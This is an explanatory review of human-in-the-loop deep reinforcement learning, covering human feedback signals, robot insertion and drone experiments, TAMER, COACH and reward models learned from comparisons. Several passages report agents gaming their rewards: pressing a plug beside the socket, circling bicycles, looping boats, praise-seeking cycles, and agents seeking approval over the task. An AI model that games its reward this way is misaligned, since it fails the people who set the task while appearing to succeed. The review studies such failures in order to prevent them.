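# Human-in-the-loop deep reinforcement learning and human-AI collaboration: methods, evidence and limits

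## What human-in-the-loop deep reinforcement learning is and what it promises

Human-in-the-loop deep reinforcement learning trains a machine to make a sequence of decisions, such as how to move a robot arm or steer a car. The machine learns by trial and error, and a person helps by scoring its attempts, comparing them, showing it how to do the task, taking over the controls or blocking an action. "Deep" refers to the neural networks that do the learning, which can work from raw inputs such as camera images. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, autonomous vehicles and games among the applications. The best-known product of the approach is probably ChatGPT, which OpenAI tuned on human judgements of its answers.

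### The learning loop

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) trained robot arms on several tasks like pushing a plug into a socket. Their set-up shows all the parts of human-in-the-loop deep reinforcement learning.

At each moment the arm is in some state, which consists of the positions and speeds of its joints, the forces on them, and the locations of the plug and socket. The agent, the program that controls the arm, picks an action, which here is a speed for each joint. The arm moves into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures success. In the simplest version of the experiment, the reward was 10 when the plug came within a small tolerance of its target position and 0 otherwise. Each attempt, called an episode, lasted at most five seconds, and the agent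 picked about six actions a second.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A good policy earns a large total reward, but later rewards are discounted, which means that a reward arriving t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 is worth about 9.6 at the first move if it is earned on the fifth move and about 7.9 if it is earned on the 25th, so a quick insertion scores higher than a slow one.

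A second network, the critic or Q-function, estimates this discounted total for a given action a in a given situation s:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, and the later rewards are those the agent would collect by following its policy from then on.

Training runs in a cycle. The agent takes the action its policy proposes, plus some random noise. The noise makes the arm explore; without it, the arm would keep doing what it already does and never find anything better. The program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a replay buffer. It then draws a batch of stored steps and moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation s′ under the policy π. Finally, it adjusts the policy towards actions the critic scores higher.

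Suppose the arm succeeds once. The critic first learns that the last move was worth 10. On later passes, it learns that the previous move was worth 9.9, the one before that 9.8, and so on back to the start of the attempt. This takes many passes, so the buffer has to keep the successful attempt for a while. Vecerik and colleagues ran 40 learning updates for every step the arm took.

On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so they have to discard older data. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions from other sources, such as an earlier policy or a person, so a program can put a person's movements into the buffer next to the agent's own.

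### Why trial and error is not enough

The first difficulty is time, since an agent may need millions of samples to learn to play a video game well, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). A robot arm that makes six decisions a second would have to move for nearly two days without a pause to collect each million. Simulators are faster, but Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, that a simulator always leaves out part of the real system, and that a policy that works in simulation sometimes fails on the real machine.

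Exploration can also do damage. Random movement is harmless in a game, but a real robot arm may bend the contacts of the plug, wear out its own joints or hit somebody. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) treats the amount of data an algorithm needs as an ethical matter, because every sample from a robot in contact with a person is a physical interaction with a human body.

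The reward is also often hard to write down. A reward of 10 for success and 0 otherwise is easy to state but hard to learn from, because an arm that moves at random may never get the plug into the socket, and a critic trained only on zeros gives the policy nothing to learn from. Designers can instead reward the agent for getting closer to the goal, but this can teach it the wrong behaviour. When Vecerik and colleagues tried it, the agent soon pressed the plug against the outside of the socket and stayed there, because that was close to the bottom of the socket, and it never explored far enough to find the opening. They solved the problem with a more elaborate reward, which had one phase for reaching the opening and another for going in, but they had to tune the weights of the phases very carefully. *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) mentions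 other well-known cases in which the agent followed the reward but didn't do what the designer wanted, including a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that kept collecting reward in a loop without completing its task.

### Where a person can enter

A person can enter this loop at five places. Anything the person feeds into training there is a human signal.

| Human signal | What the person does | What it changes in the loop |
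|---|---|---|
| Score | Watches the arm and marks a movement as good or bad | The reward: the score replaces it or adds to it |
| Comparison | Watches two attempts and picks the better one | The reward, by way of a reward model, a network that learns to predict the person's judgement |
| Demonstration | Guides the arm through a whole insertion | The replay buffer, often before the agent has tried anything |
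| Takeover | Seizes the controls when the plug jams, frees it and hands control back | The action, and through it the contents of the buffer |
| Veto | Blocks a movement that would bend the contacts | The action, before the arm carries it out |

These kinds of input require different abilities from the person. Someone who gives scores has to judge well but doesn't need to be able to do the task, so scoring helps when the task is too hard for people. Comparison requires even less. The 2026 survey on human-robot interaction gives the example of rehabilitation patients, who may be unable to demonstrate a movement but can say which of two they prefer.

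A demonstration takes more skill to give and carries more information. Vecerik and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations per task, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time, and loaded them into the buffer before training began. With these, the agent learned from the plain reward nearly as well as from the hand-tuned one, and it usually came to insert the part in a quarter to half of the steps its teachers had needed. In simulation, a single demonstration was enough for the agent to learn to insert a flexible clip. The paper's evidence from a physical arm is thin because it comes from only two runs. In a later paper, *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues, 2018), a real robot solved two insertion tasks in under ten minutes of interaction.

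Takeovers and vetoes require a person to be present while the agent acts. A takeover shows the agent what to do in the situations where it goes wrong, whereas a veto only rules out an action, so the replacement has to come from elsewhere. Retzlaff and colleagues still say vetoes can speed up learning, because they keep the agent from wasting attempts on movements an expert knows are useless.

### Teacher, guard and partner

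A person can play several roles, and the kind of signal they give does not determine which. During training, they can be a teacher, whose signals are meant to improve the policy, or a guard, who is meant to prevent damage while the policy is still bad. Once the agent is in use, they can be a partner who shares the work or a supervisor who watches over it. One takeover can serve two of these purposes. For example, when a person stops the robot arm from crushing the plug, their correction is also stored in the buffer for training.

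The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these roles. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines it as a set of human oversight mechanisms that may apply anywhere from data collection to the finished model's output. This breadth causes much confusion, because authors and vendors can present evidence about one role as if it settled a question about another. A low number of accidents during training shows that the human guard was effective, but not how the policy will behave without the guard. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a paper on autonomous driving, warns that an agent whose trainer takes over without limit may come to depend on the trainer and fail when tested without one. Similarly, a policy that inserts plugs perfectly on its own may still work poorly with the person at the next station.

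In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) distinguish systems by who makes the decisions. A program that recommends videos decides for itself and takes corrections from people. A program that warns a physician about a drug only advises, and the physician would be treating patients even without it. They argue that many advisory systems are called "human-in-the-loop" and that researchers then evaluate them by the program's accuracy, when they should measure the effects on the physician's decisions and the patient's health. Their argument is conceptual and they report no experiment, but it applies directly to human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, where an agent's success rate is the right measure of how well a person has taught it but a poor measure of how well the two work together.

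### What the advocates promise

Arabneydi and colleagues list four benefits: higher performance, because the system combines human and machine strengths; faster training with less computation; safety and robustness, because people can step in to prevent harmful behaviour and supply new information when circumstances change; and a process that is "intuitive and transparent". They present these as features of the approach, but their own experiments, which simulate drones defending an area, mainly concern speed and performance.

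Those two promises have the most direct support, including two studies in which people teach the agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that guidance from 40 people improved both the efficiency and the result of training, and the method did not require them to be experts. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, report near-perfect success on real-robot tasks such as plugging in a USB cable, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training.

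The promise of safety usually concerns the human's role in guarding against unsafe actions during training. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), for instance, presents human input as a way to reduce the risk of unsafe exploration by a car learning to drive. Robustness once the system is in use is a separate claim that needs its own tests.

Advocates of human involvement disagree about transparency. Arabneydi and colleagues treat it as a result of having a person in the loop. Retzlaff and colleagues hold that people cannot guide or trust an agent they do not understand, and that the tools for explaining such agents are underdeveloped at every stage. The second view seems more plausible, because a person who takes control from an agent learns that something went wrong but may not know why.

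The promise of a lighter workload is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the literature. *HAIM-DRL* aims to reduce the trainer's mental load by slightly penalizing the agent for actions that provoke a takeover, so that fewer takeovers are needed. The load is lighter compared with having to correct the same fault repeatedly. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "human bottleneck" in which the work demands constant vigilance, and fatigue, delay and cost limit how long and how widely anyone can train this way. *UniIntervene++* (2026) likewise finds that existing takeover methods generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, choose when to intervene and produce the correction. Both papers propose to automate the person's part, so they have a reason to stress the burden, but *From Learning to Mastery*, which keeps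 the person, also says that continuous oversight places heavy demands on operators.

The last promise is better teamwork. Retzlaff and colleagues describe a vision of teams in which the person contributes experience and knowledge of the field, the robot contributes force, speed and precision, and both reach their full potential. There is still little evidence for it. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) searched for studies in which real people trained a robot through feedback and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the people. They screened 199 records and kept 20. Of these, ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Five measured mental workload, and trust and perceived safety were each measured in one.

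### People are always in the loop

Retzlaff and colleagues also argue, more radically, that all reinforcement learning has people in the loop, even when it produces a fully autonomous agent. They divide the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and find people making the important decisions in each phase. Specialists define the task, the available actions and the reward. Experts may guide the training. Someone then judges whether the policy is ready or needs more work, and someone decides where to use it and whether it should keep learning. Taylor, a co-author of the survey, had made the same case a year earlier against the view that maximising reward is enough to produce most intelligent abilities. He replied that the reward has to come from somewhere, and at present a person defines it.

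Calling every deep reinforcement learning system human-in-the-loop seems right, and it is useful to anyone who has to judge one. In the plug experiments, people chose the task, the sensors, the tolerance that counted as success and the length of an attempt, and a mistake in any of these would have affected the policy as surely as a bad demonstration. But a label that fits every system can't be used to distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. Claims about speed, safety or teamwork need the narrower sense, in which a person supplies a signal while the agent trains, or works with it or supervises it once deployed.

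Someone who wants to build such a system, or has to assess one, then needs answers to these questions:

1. Which human signal suits the task and the people available, and how much of it does training need?
2. If people score or compare, how does the program turn their judgements into a reward, and does the agent learn the task or only how to please them?
3. If people take over, what should the agent learn from it: the correction, the fact that someone had to step in, or both?
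4. What keeps the agent from doing damage before it has learned?
5. What happens when the human signal comes late, contradicts itself or is wrong?
6. How often does the agent succeed when nobody can step in?
7. Do the person and the agent together do better than the better of the two alone?
8. Once the agent is at work, will a supervisor notice a failure, and in time to do something about it?

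## Choosing what the person supplies, and how much

The best signal for a task depends on what the available people can do, how long they can keep doing it and whether the machine can wait for them.

| Human signal | What it tells the agent | Skill and attention it costs | How fast the person must react | When it is unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How good one piece of behaviour was, but not what would have been better | Judging well on a steady scale | Within a few seconds if the person scores live; no limit with recordings | Nobody can tell good from bad by watching |
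| Comparison | Which of two attempts was better, but not by how much | Judging well; little effort per answer, but many answers | No limit with recordings | Both attempts look equally hopeless, or they differ in something the person can't see |
| Demonstration | One complete way to do the task, but little about getting out of trouble | Doing the task through the machine's controls, usually after practice | At the speed of the task, though the person can start again | Nobody can do the task or work the controls |
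| Takeover | Where the agent goes wrong, and one way to continue | Doing the task from an awkward starting point, and watching all the time | Before the attempt fails, often within a second or two | The agent is too fast to follow, or one person has to watch many agents |
| Veto | That an action is unacceptable, but not what to do instead | Foreseeing harm, and watching all the time | Before the machine moves | The machine can't wait for an answer |

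Signals that put the person in control generally need the most skill. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) sorts training methods by who holds control. The person holds it during a demonstration, both parties share it when the person can intervene, and the machine holds it when the person only evaluates. The person's role is meant to shrink as the policy improves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) developed this scheme further and found that combining demonstrations with interventions taught an agent faster than traditional supervised learning did.

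Someone who can do a task by hand may struggle to do it through a robot. *How to Train Your Robots* (2025) compared three ways of recording demonstrations with 12 university students, half of them experts at training robots. The students felt confident after less practice when they moved the robot's arm by hand than when they steered it with virtual-reality equipment or a spacemouse, a knob that moves in all directions. People who can't produce the right action may still know how to improve a wrong one. *CueLearner* (2025) uses this kind of relative feedback so that the trainer doesn't have to supply the best action.

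Each comparison takes little effort, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 18 options need 18 scores but 153 comparisons. Participants in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study on assistive robots, had 153 comparisons to make and had finished only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Scoring seems less demanding. Eight people who rated recorded behaviour for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) generally didn't find it difficult.

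A program can ask fewer questions if it chooses them well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations, in which people attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot works out which aspects the demonstrations left open, picks pairs of movements that differ in those aspects and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, these targeted questions outperformed the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few of them, and in a user study both the targeting and the explanations helped. The robot only had to learn weights for a list of known features, so the gain may not carry over to a reward model that starts from camera images.

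It also matters whether the program asks for feedback or the person has to volunteer it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that answering a request is quicker and easier, while unprompted feedback takes more attention because the person must also spot the right moment for it. Takeovers are usually unprompted, so someone who can comfortably compare clips for half an hour may not be able to supervise a robot for as long.

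### An algorithm that takes several signals

A designer can combine several signals. Arabneydi and colleagues built an algorithm that accepts actions, rewards and demonstrations from a person. It has a policy and a critic, like the agent that learned to insert plugs, but the person can influence how it acts, what it stores and how it learns.

At each step, the algorithm chooses at random between three actions:

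- the policy's own action, with probability 1 − ε
- the policy's action plus random noise, with probability ε(1 − φ)
- the human's action, with probability εφ

Here ε is the probability of exploring and φ is the human share of that exploration. With ε = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, the policy acts alone 70% of the time, the policy plus noise acts 15% of the time, and the human acts the remaining 15%. Because ε falls during training, the human's share of all actions falls too, reaching 5% at ε = 0.1 with the same φ.

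This rule is awkward for a real person because a robot arm that makes six decisions a second would need a human action nearly once a second, at random moments, and nobody could give considered answers at that rate. However, Arabneydi and colleagues let the person influence φ and so decide when to act, which makes the rule much more like a takeover.

The program then stores each step in a human buffer or an agent buffer, depending on who chose the action, and draws its training batches from both. The designer can therefore also set the amount of advice by choosing how much of each batch comes from the human buffer. Suppose the person chose 150 of the last 1,000 actions. If half of each batch comes from the human buffer, the program replays each human step nearly six times as often as each agent step.

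The critic's target includes any reward the person gives:

target = r + r_H + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the task's own reward and r_H is the person's, and the last term drops out when the episode ends. If r is 0 at this step, r_H is 1, γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the next situation is 5, the target is 5.95, compared with 4.95 without the person's reward. The person's reward also raises the critic's estimates for the earlier moves that led there. If r_H is large compared with r, the agent may learn to seek approval and neglect the task, so the builder has to choose the size of r_H carefully.

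The policy's loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, combines two aims, with a weight β between 0 and 1:

loss = −βQ(s, a) + (1 − β)(π(s) − a)²

The program averages this over the batch and adds a penalty on large actions. The first term moves the policy towards actions the critic rates highly (self-learning), and the second moves it towards the action in the buffer (imitation). β sets the balance between the two, from imitation only at 0 to self-learning only at 1, and the designer can change it during training.

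As printed, the self-learning term in this formula cannot improve the policy, because its a is the action stored in the buffer, which doesn't change when the policy does. Arabneydi and colleagues presumably meant the usual version, Q(s, π(s)), which is the critic's estimate for the action the policy would choose now. The imitation term also causes a problem if the batch comes from both buffers, because the policy will then copy its own old actions along with the person's. Their drone experiment avoids this by copying the expert where there is advice and using the critic where there is none.

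### The drone experiments

The experiments use a simulator in which defending drones have to stop enemy drones from reaching a restricted area. The control system has three layers. A human supervisor at the top can overrule everything below, and a fixed rule in the middle sends each defender after the closest enemy. The bottom layer, the only one that learns, is a neural network that steers the defender towards its target.

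Arabneydi and colleagues trained the agent for 1,000 trials, saved it every ten trials and repeated the process ten times. They then tested the saved agents by measuring how often the defenders won. An agent that received an expert's actions and rewards 10% of the time learned faster and performed better than one that trained alone. With 20% advice, it did better still and its results varied less. They suggest that advice directs the learning, so the agent is less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. With 100% advice, where the agent only imitated the expert, the results depended heavily on the training set-up and the agent did badly on new configurations. They attribute this to the agent having no chance to explore.

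They conclude that the amount of advice should be neither too large nor too small. This is plausible, but they report results for only 10%, 20% and 100%, so the best share could just as well be 30% or 80%. It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to the actions the expert chose or to the share of each batch that came from the human buffer, which anyone copying the 20% setting would need to know.

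A bigger problem is that none of this advice came from a human. It came from two simulated humans, one a hand-written algorithm and the other an agent that had already learned the task. One real person took part, but only at test time. The experiment therefore shows that an agent learns faster with a competent program as its teacher. Arabneydi and colleagues acknowledge this, call the set-up a proof of concept and plan to use real people later.

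In a larger simulation, 50 defending drones trained with 20% advice quickly stopped 100 enemy drones. Arabneydi and colleagues take this as a sign of the importance of human-AI collaboration, since no operator could handle so many drones in real time. But they describe no human role in the defence, and they don't compare these defenders with 50 trained without advice. The result better supports the design of the bottom layer, in which each defender considers only its own target, so the same policy works for any number of drones.

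The real person helped in a decoy attack, in which five defenders faced three enemies and the two closest to the restricted area were decoys that drew attention away from the third. The trained system failed to stop the attack alone but succeeded with the operator's help. This is a demonstration rather than a trial, because it covers one scenario designed to be hard for the system and doesn't measure how often an operator rescues the defence or makes things worse. The weakness probably lies in the fixed middle layer, since decoys can easily mislead a rule that always picks the closest enemy. A better rule might have solved the problem without an operator.

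### Simulated humans

Many researchers replace people with programs in this way because people are slow and expensive, and no two sessions with them are alike. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on data sets of 10,000 pieces of feedback. At ten seconds per piece, a person would need about 28 hours to produce one such set.

Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback, including scores, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten simulated environments. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no general advantage, and other types matched or beat them. However, the feedback was simulated and unusually good. The researchers computed scores and comparisons from the task's true reward, skipped pairs that were nearly equal, and kept only corrections that improved on what the agent had done. They also tested feedback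 with random errors, but acknowledge that real feedback may contain other biases.

Real people don't always judge by the true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward shown on screen. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that earns a high reward can look clumsy. Designers often ask people for their preferences because the written reward misses something, so these choices aren't necessarily mistakes.

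For takeovers, the difference between real and simulated people is large. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people with experience of steering robots supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The study also trained a reference policy for each task to estimate how many steps remained to the goal after any action. On average, the arm needed 3.16 times as many steps after a person's action in a takeover as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the arm further from the goal than before, and the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

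The participants also tended to step in later, waiting until the arm had stopped making progress, whereas some simulated humans take over as soon as the agent picks a bad action. The timing affects which algorithm looks best. A method that simply copies corrections did well with a simulated human that reacts to single bad actions, while the method of Luo and colleagues did better with one that steps in at random. Neither simulated human produced the same ranking as real people did when four participants trained six algorithms on two tasks.

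Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated human that takes over when progress stalls, and it reproduced the real ranking exactly. This is encouraging, but a ranking of six algorithms by four people is a small test, and their own algorithm came first. The simulated human was also poor at predicting individual takeovers, since real people took over at fewer than one in five of the moments it predicted.

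Simulated humans may be good enough when the task is to score recorded behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found only a small performance gap between agents that learned from people's ratings and agents that learned from simulated ratings, even though people often gave different ratings to attempts with similar total rewards. The quality of the expert matters more when the task is to advise on actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of a simulated expert and found that most algorithms did well when the expert was perfect, but the differences between algorithms grew as the expert got worse. The drone agent would probably have gained less from real advisers than it did from the two programs that advised it.

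### How much help is enough

More human help usually improves the agent, but each addition helps less. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) measured this on four robot tasks, with 0 to 50 episodes per task in which a person intervened.

| Intervention episodes per task | Average success rate | Gain from the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | – |
| 10 | 78.5% | 9.5 points |
| 20 | 83.5% | 5 points |
| 30 | 87% | 3.5 points |
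| 40 | 89% | 2 points |
| 50 | 90.5% | 1.5 points |

The method steers a finished policy without retraining it, so the numbers may differ for reinforcement learning. The procedure is still worth copying. A team can collect help in small blocks, test the agent after each one and stop when the next block isn't worth collecting.

The drone agent's failure at 100% advice doesn't contradict these figures, because the two experiments varied different things. In *PreferenceFlow*, the human data was added to everything else, whereas in the drone experiment more advice meant the agent got less experience of its own, and at 100% it had none. Its failure is an argument against training without exploration, not evidence that a large amount of human data is harmful. Vecerik and colleagues loaded 100 demonstrations into the buffer, and the agent still did well because it then practised by itself.

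Between the extremes, the exact mix may not matter much. In *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) tried various proportions of demonstrations in a similar drone simulator, saw no significant effect and settled on 30%.

The subject of the advice can matter more than the amount. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, tested this on a small grid, without deep learning. The agent had to reach a goal on a frozen lake of 144 tiles, a fifth of them holes. Without advice, it succeeded about 700 times in 10,000 attempts. It succeeded 9,768 times when one of the authors, who knew the map, gave it advice on 10% of the tiles before it started, and 8,051 times with advice on only 5%, or about seven tiles. When a program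 gave the advice instead, covering every tile worked no better than covering only the holes and the goal.

In these results, the agent treated the advice as certain. When Dagenais and David set the uncertainty of the advice to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, successes with 10% coverage fell to 3,489, and at 0.8 they fell to 1,126. Few real tasks have an adviser who knows where all the hazards are, so the gains from a little advice will usually be smaller.

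A robot's operator can find out where the agent gets stuck. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the operator looks for positions where the policy often fails and puts the robot back there to practise. If practice isn't enough, the operator records extra demonstrations. The paper also reports that how useful demonstrations were depended strongly on the operators' recording habits, so 100 demonstrations from one person may help much less than 100 from another.

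The number of takeovers is not fixed in advance. *GAINS* (2026) found that the takeover rate fell during training for every method it compared, which makes the total hard to interpret. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, their method used 17 takeovers and then completed the task in half of the tests, while a rival method used 36 and never completed it. An agent that learns faster gets stuck less often, so people have less reason to take over. The lower count therefore does not show that the robot did better because it got less help.

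Liu et al.'s AutoSERL system starts from one demonstration and needs no live help after that. But a single demonstration shows only one way of doing the task, which may not be the best.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) points out that guidance which helps early in training can hold the policy back later, when it can improve only by departing from the person's imperfect actions. In Arabneydi and colleagues' algorithm, a designer can allow for this by raising β over time, so that the agent imitates at first and relies more on its own critic later, and by drawing fewer samples from the human buffer.

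## Training on scores and comparisons

The most obvious way to use a person's score is to add it to the task's own reward, as Arabneydi and colleagues do, but this can go wrong. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which agents that treated scores as rewards fell into "positive reward cycles", repeating a loop of actions because it kept earning praise. For example, if a trainer praises a robot for every step towards a door but forgets to scold it for stepping back, the robot earns more reward by pacing back and forth than by going through the door.

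### Live scores

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, avoids this by treating a score as a value to predict. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which estimates the score the person would give action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't add up future scores as a critic adds up future rewards, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect praise. It can ignore future scores because the person judging an action has presumably considered where it leads.

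The original TAMER used a linear model, which is too simple to learn from raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network, which they trained to minimise

loss = w(Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Here h is the score the person gave, and w is a weight that links the score to recent actions. People need a moment to react, so w is above zero only for actions from about 0.2 to 4 seconds before the score. To make the most of a small number of scores, Warnell and colleagues first trained part of the network on random play to compress the screen into 100 numbers. They also kept every score in a replay buffer and reused it during training.

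Warnell and colleagues had nine people each spend 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images, after a ten-minute practice session. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than the person who had trained them. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same time. The study tested only Bowling, which suits the method unusually well because it has just four actions, its points come too rarely for ordinary trial and error, and anyone watching can tell a good throw from a bad one.

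Predicting scores only makes sense if a person would give the same action the same score each time. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain tiles. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the passable route, and people scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was 9.8 from people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it behave passably, and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well. People were evidently judging whether the dog had improved.

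MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, which treats a score as a judgement relative to what the agent does now. The technical term for this quantity is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value that a critic estimates, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the current policy might choose. Suppose driving towards a ball has a Q of 10 for a robot and waiting has a Q of 6. If the robot drives 25% of the time and waits otherwise, V is 7 and the advantage of driving, Q minus V, is 3. Once the robot drives 90% of the time, V is 9.6 and the advantage falls to 0.4. A trainer who scores by advantage will therefore praise the same good action less as the robot improves.

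COACH uses the score directly to change the policy. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score less likely, and a larger score has a larger effect. Fading praise does no harm in COACH but distorts TAMER's estimates, as the following example shows. At first the robot mostly drives away from the ball, so the trainer gives 2 points when it waits and 4 when it drives towards the ball. Later it drives towards the ball nearly every time, and the trainer gives only 1 point for this. TAMER's squared error is smallest when its estimate is the average of the scores so far.

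| Score for driving to the ball | TAMER's estimate for driving | TAMER's estimate for waiting | TAMER's next choice | Effect of the score in COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Drive | Driving becomes much more likely |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | Drive | Driving becomes a little more likely |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Either | Driving becomes a little more likely |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2 | Wait | Driving becomes a little more likely |

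The TAMER agent abandons the right action after three weak but positive scores. MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They taught it with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one small reward for this, it drove forward.

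COACH taught the TurtleBot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, whereas TAMER taught it only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and used strategies that suit it, so the comparison probably favours COACH. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a later variant of COACH converges if the scores equal the advantage. However, the advantage depends on the agent's policy, which a real trainer can only guess at by watching the agent. The version for deep networks, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), is less demanding because the trainer gives only −1, 0 or 1, which sets the direction of each change to the policy but not its size.

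### Comparisons and the reward model

Both methods need someone to watch the agent while it learns. This is practical for 15 minutes of Bowling but not for the hundreds or thousands of hours that many agents need. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) solved this problem by training a reward model to stand in for the person. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons on simpler tasks, but this paper applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, and the way developers now train chatbots comes from it.

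Three processes run side by side. The agent practises, trying to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts. The program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from this practice, and a person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says they can't be compared. The reward model learns from all the answers so far.

To learn from a choice, the reward model needs a rule that connects rewards to preferences. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, then

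P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Only the difference between the totals matters. If they are equal, the formula predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers clip 1. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and if it is higher by 5, the chance is 99.3%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

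Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the person's choices. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the clip the person chose. With a difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. If people compare many such pairs and choose the first clip 73% of the time, the best fit is a difference of ln(73/27), or about 1.

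Suppose the raters are careless and give the opposite of their real answer one time in five. The first clip's share drops from 73% to 64%, and the fitted difference drops from 1 to 0.57. The reward model still ranks the clips correctly, so random mistakes mainly increase the amount of data it needs. Shared mistakes are much worse. If 60% of the answers favour the inferior clip because it looks better, the fitted difference becomes −0.41. The agent then gets more reward for behaving worse, and more comparisons only reinforce the wrong ranking.

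A single mistaken answer can also distort the fit when one clip is obviously better. At a difference of 5, the formula gives a wrong answer only a 0.7% chance, so a wrong answer affects the fit about 150 times as strongly as a right one. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95% and reduces the effect of that wrong answer by almost 90%.

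| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed: better than training on the true score in one driving game, stuck on the first level of another game |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
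| Keeping level with other cars in the driving game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, though changes of background confused the agent |

The last three tasks had no reward to begin with. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and that the result was less elegant than the one they got from under an hour of comparisons. In the robot tasks and the games, a comparison made by a person was usually a little less useful than one made by a simulated human that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Each result with real people comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

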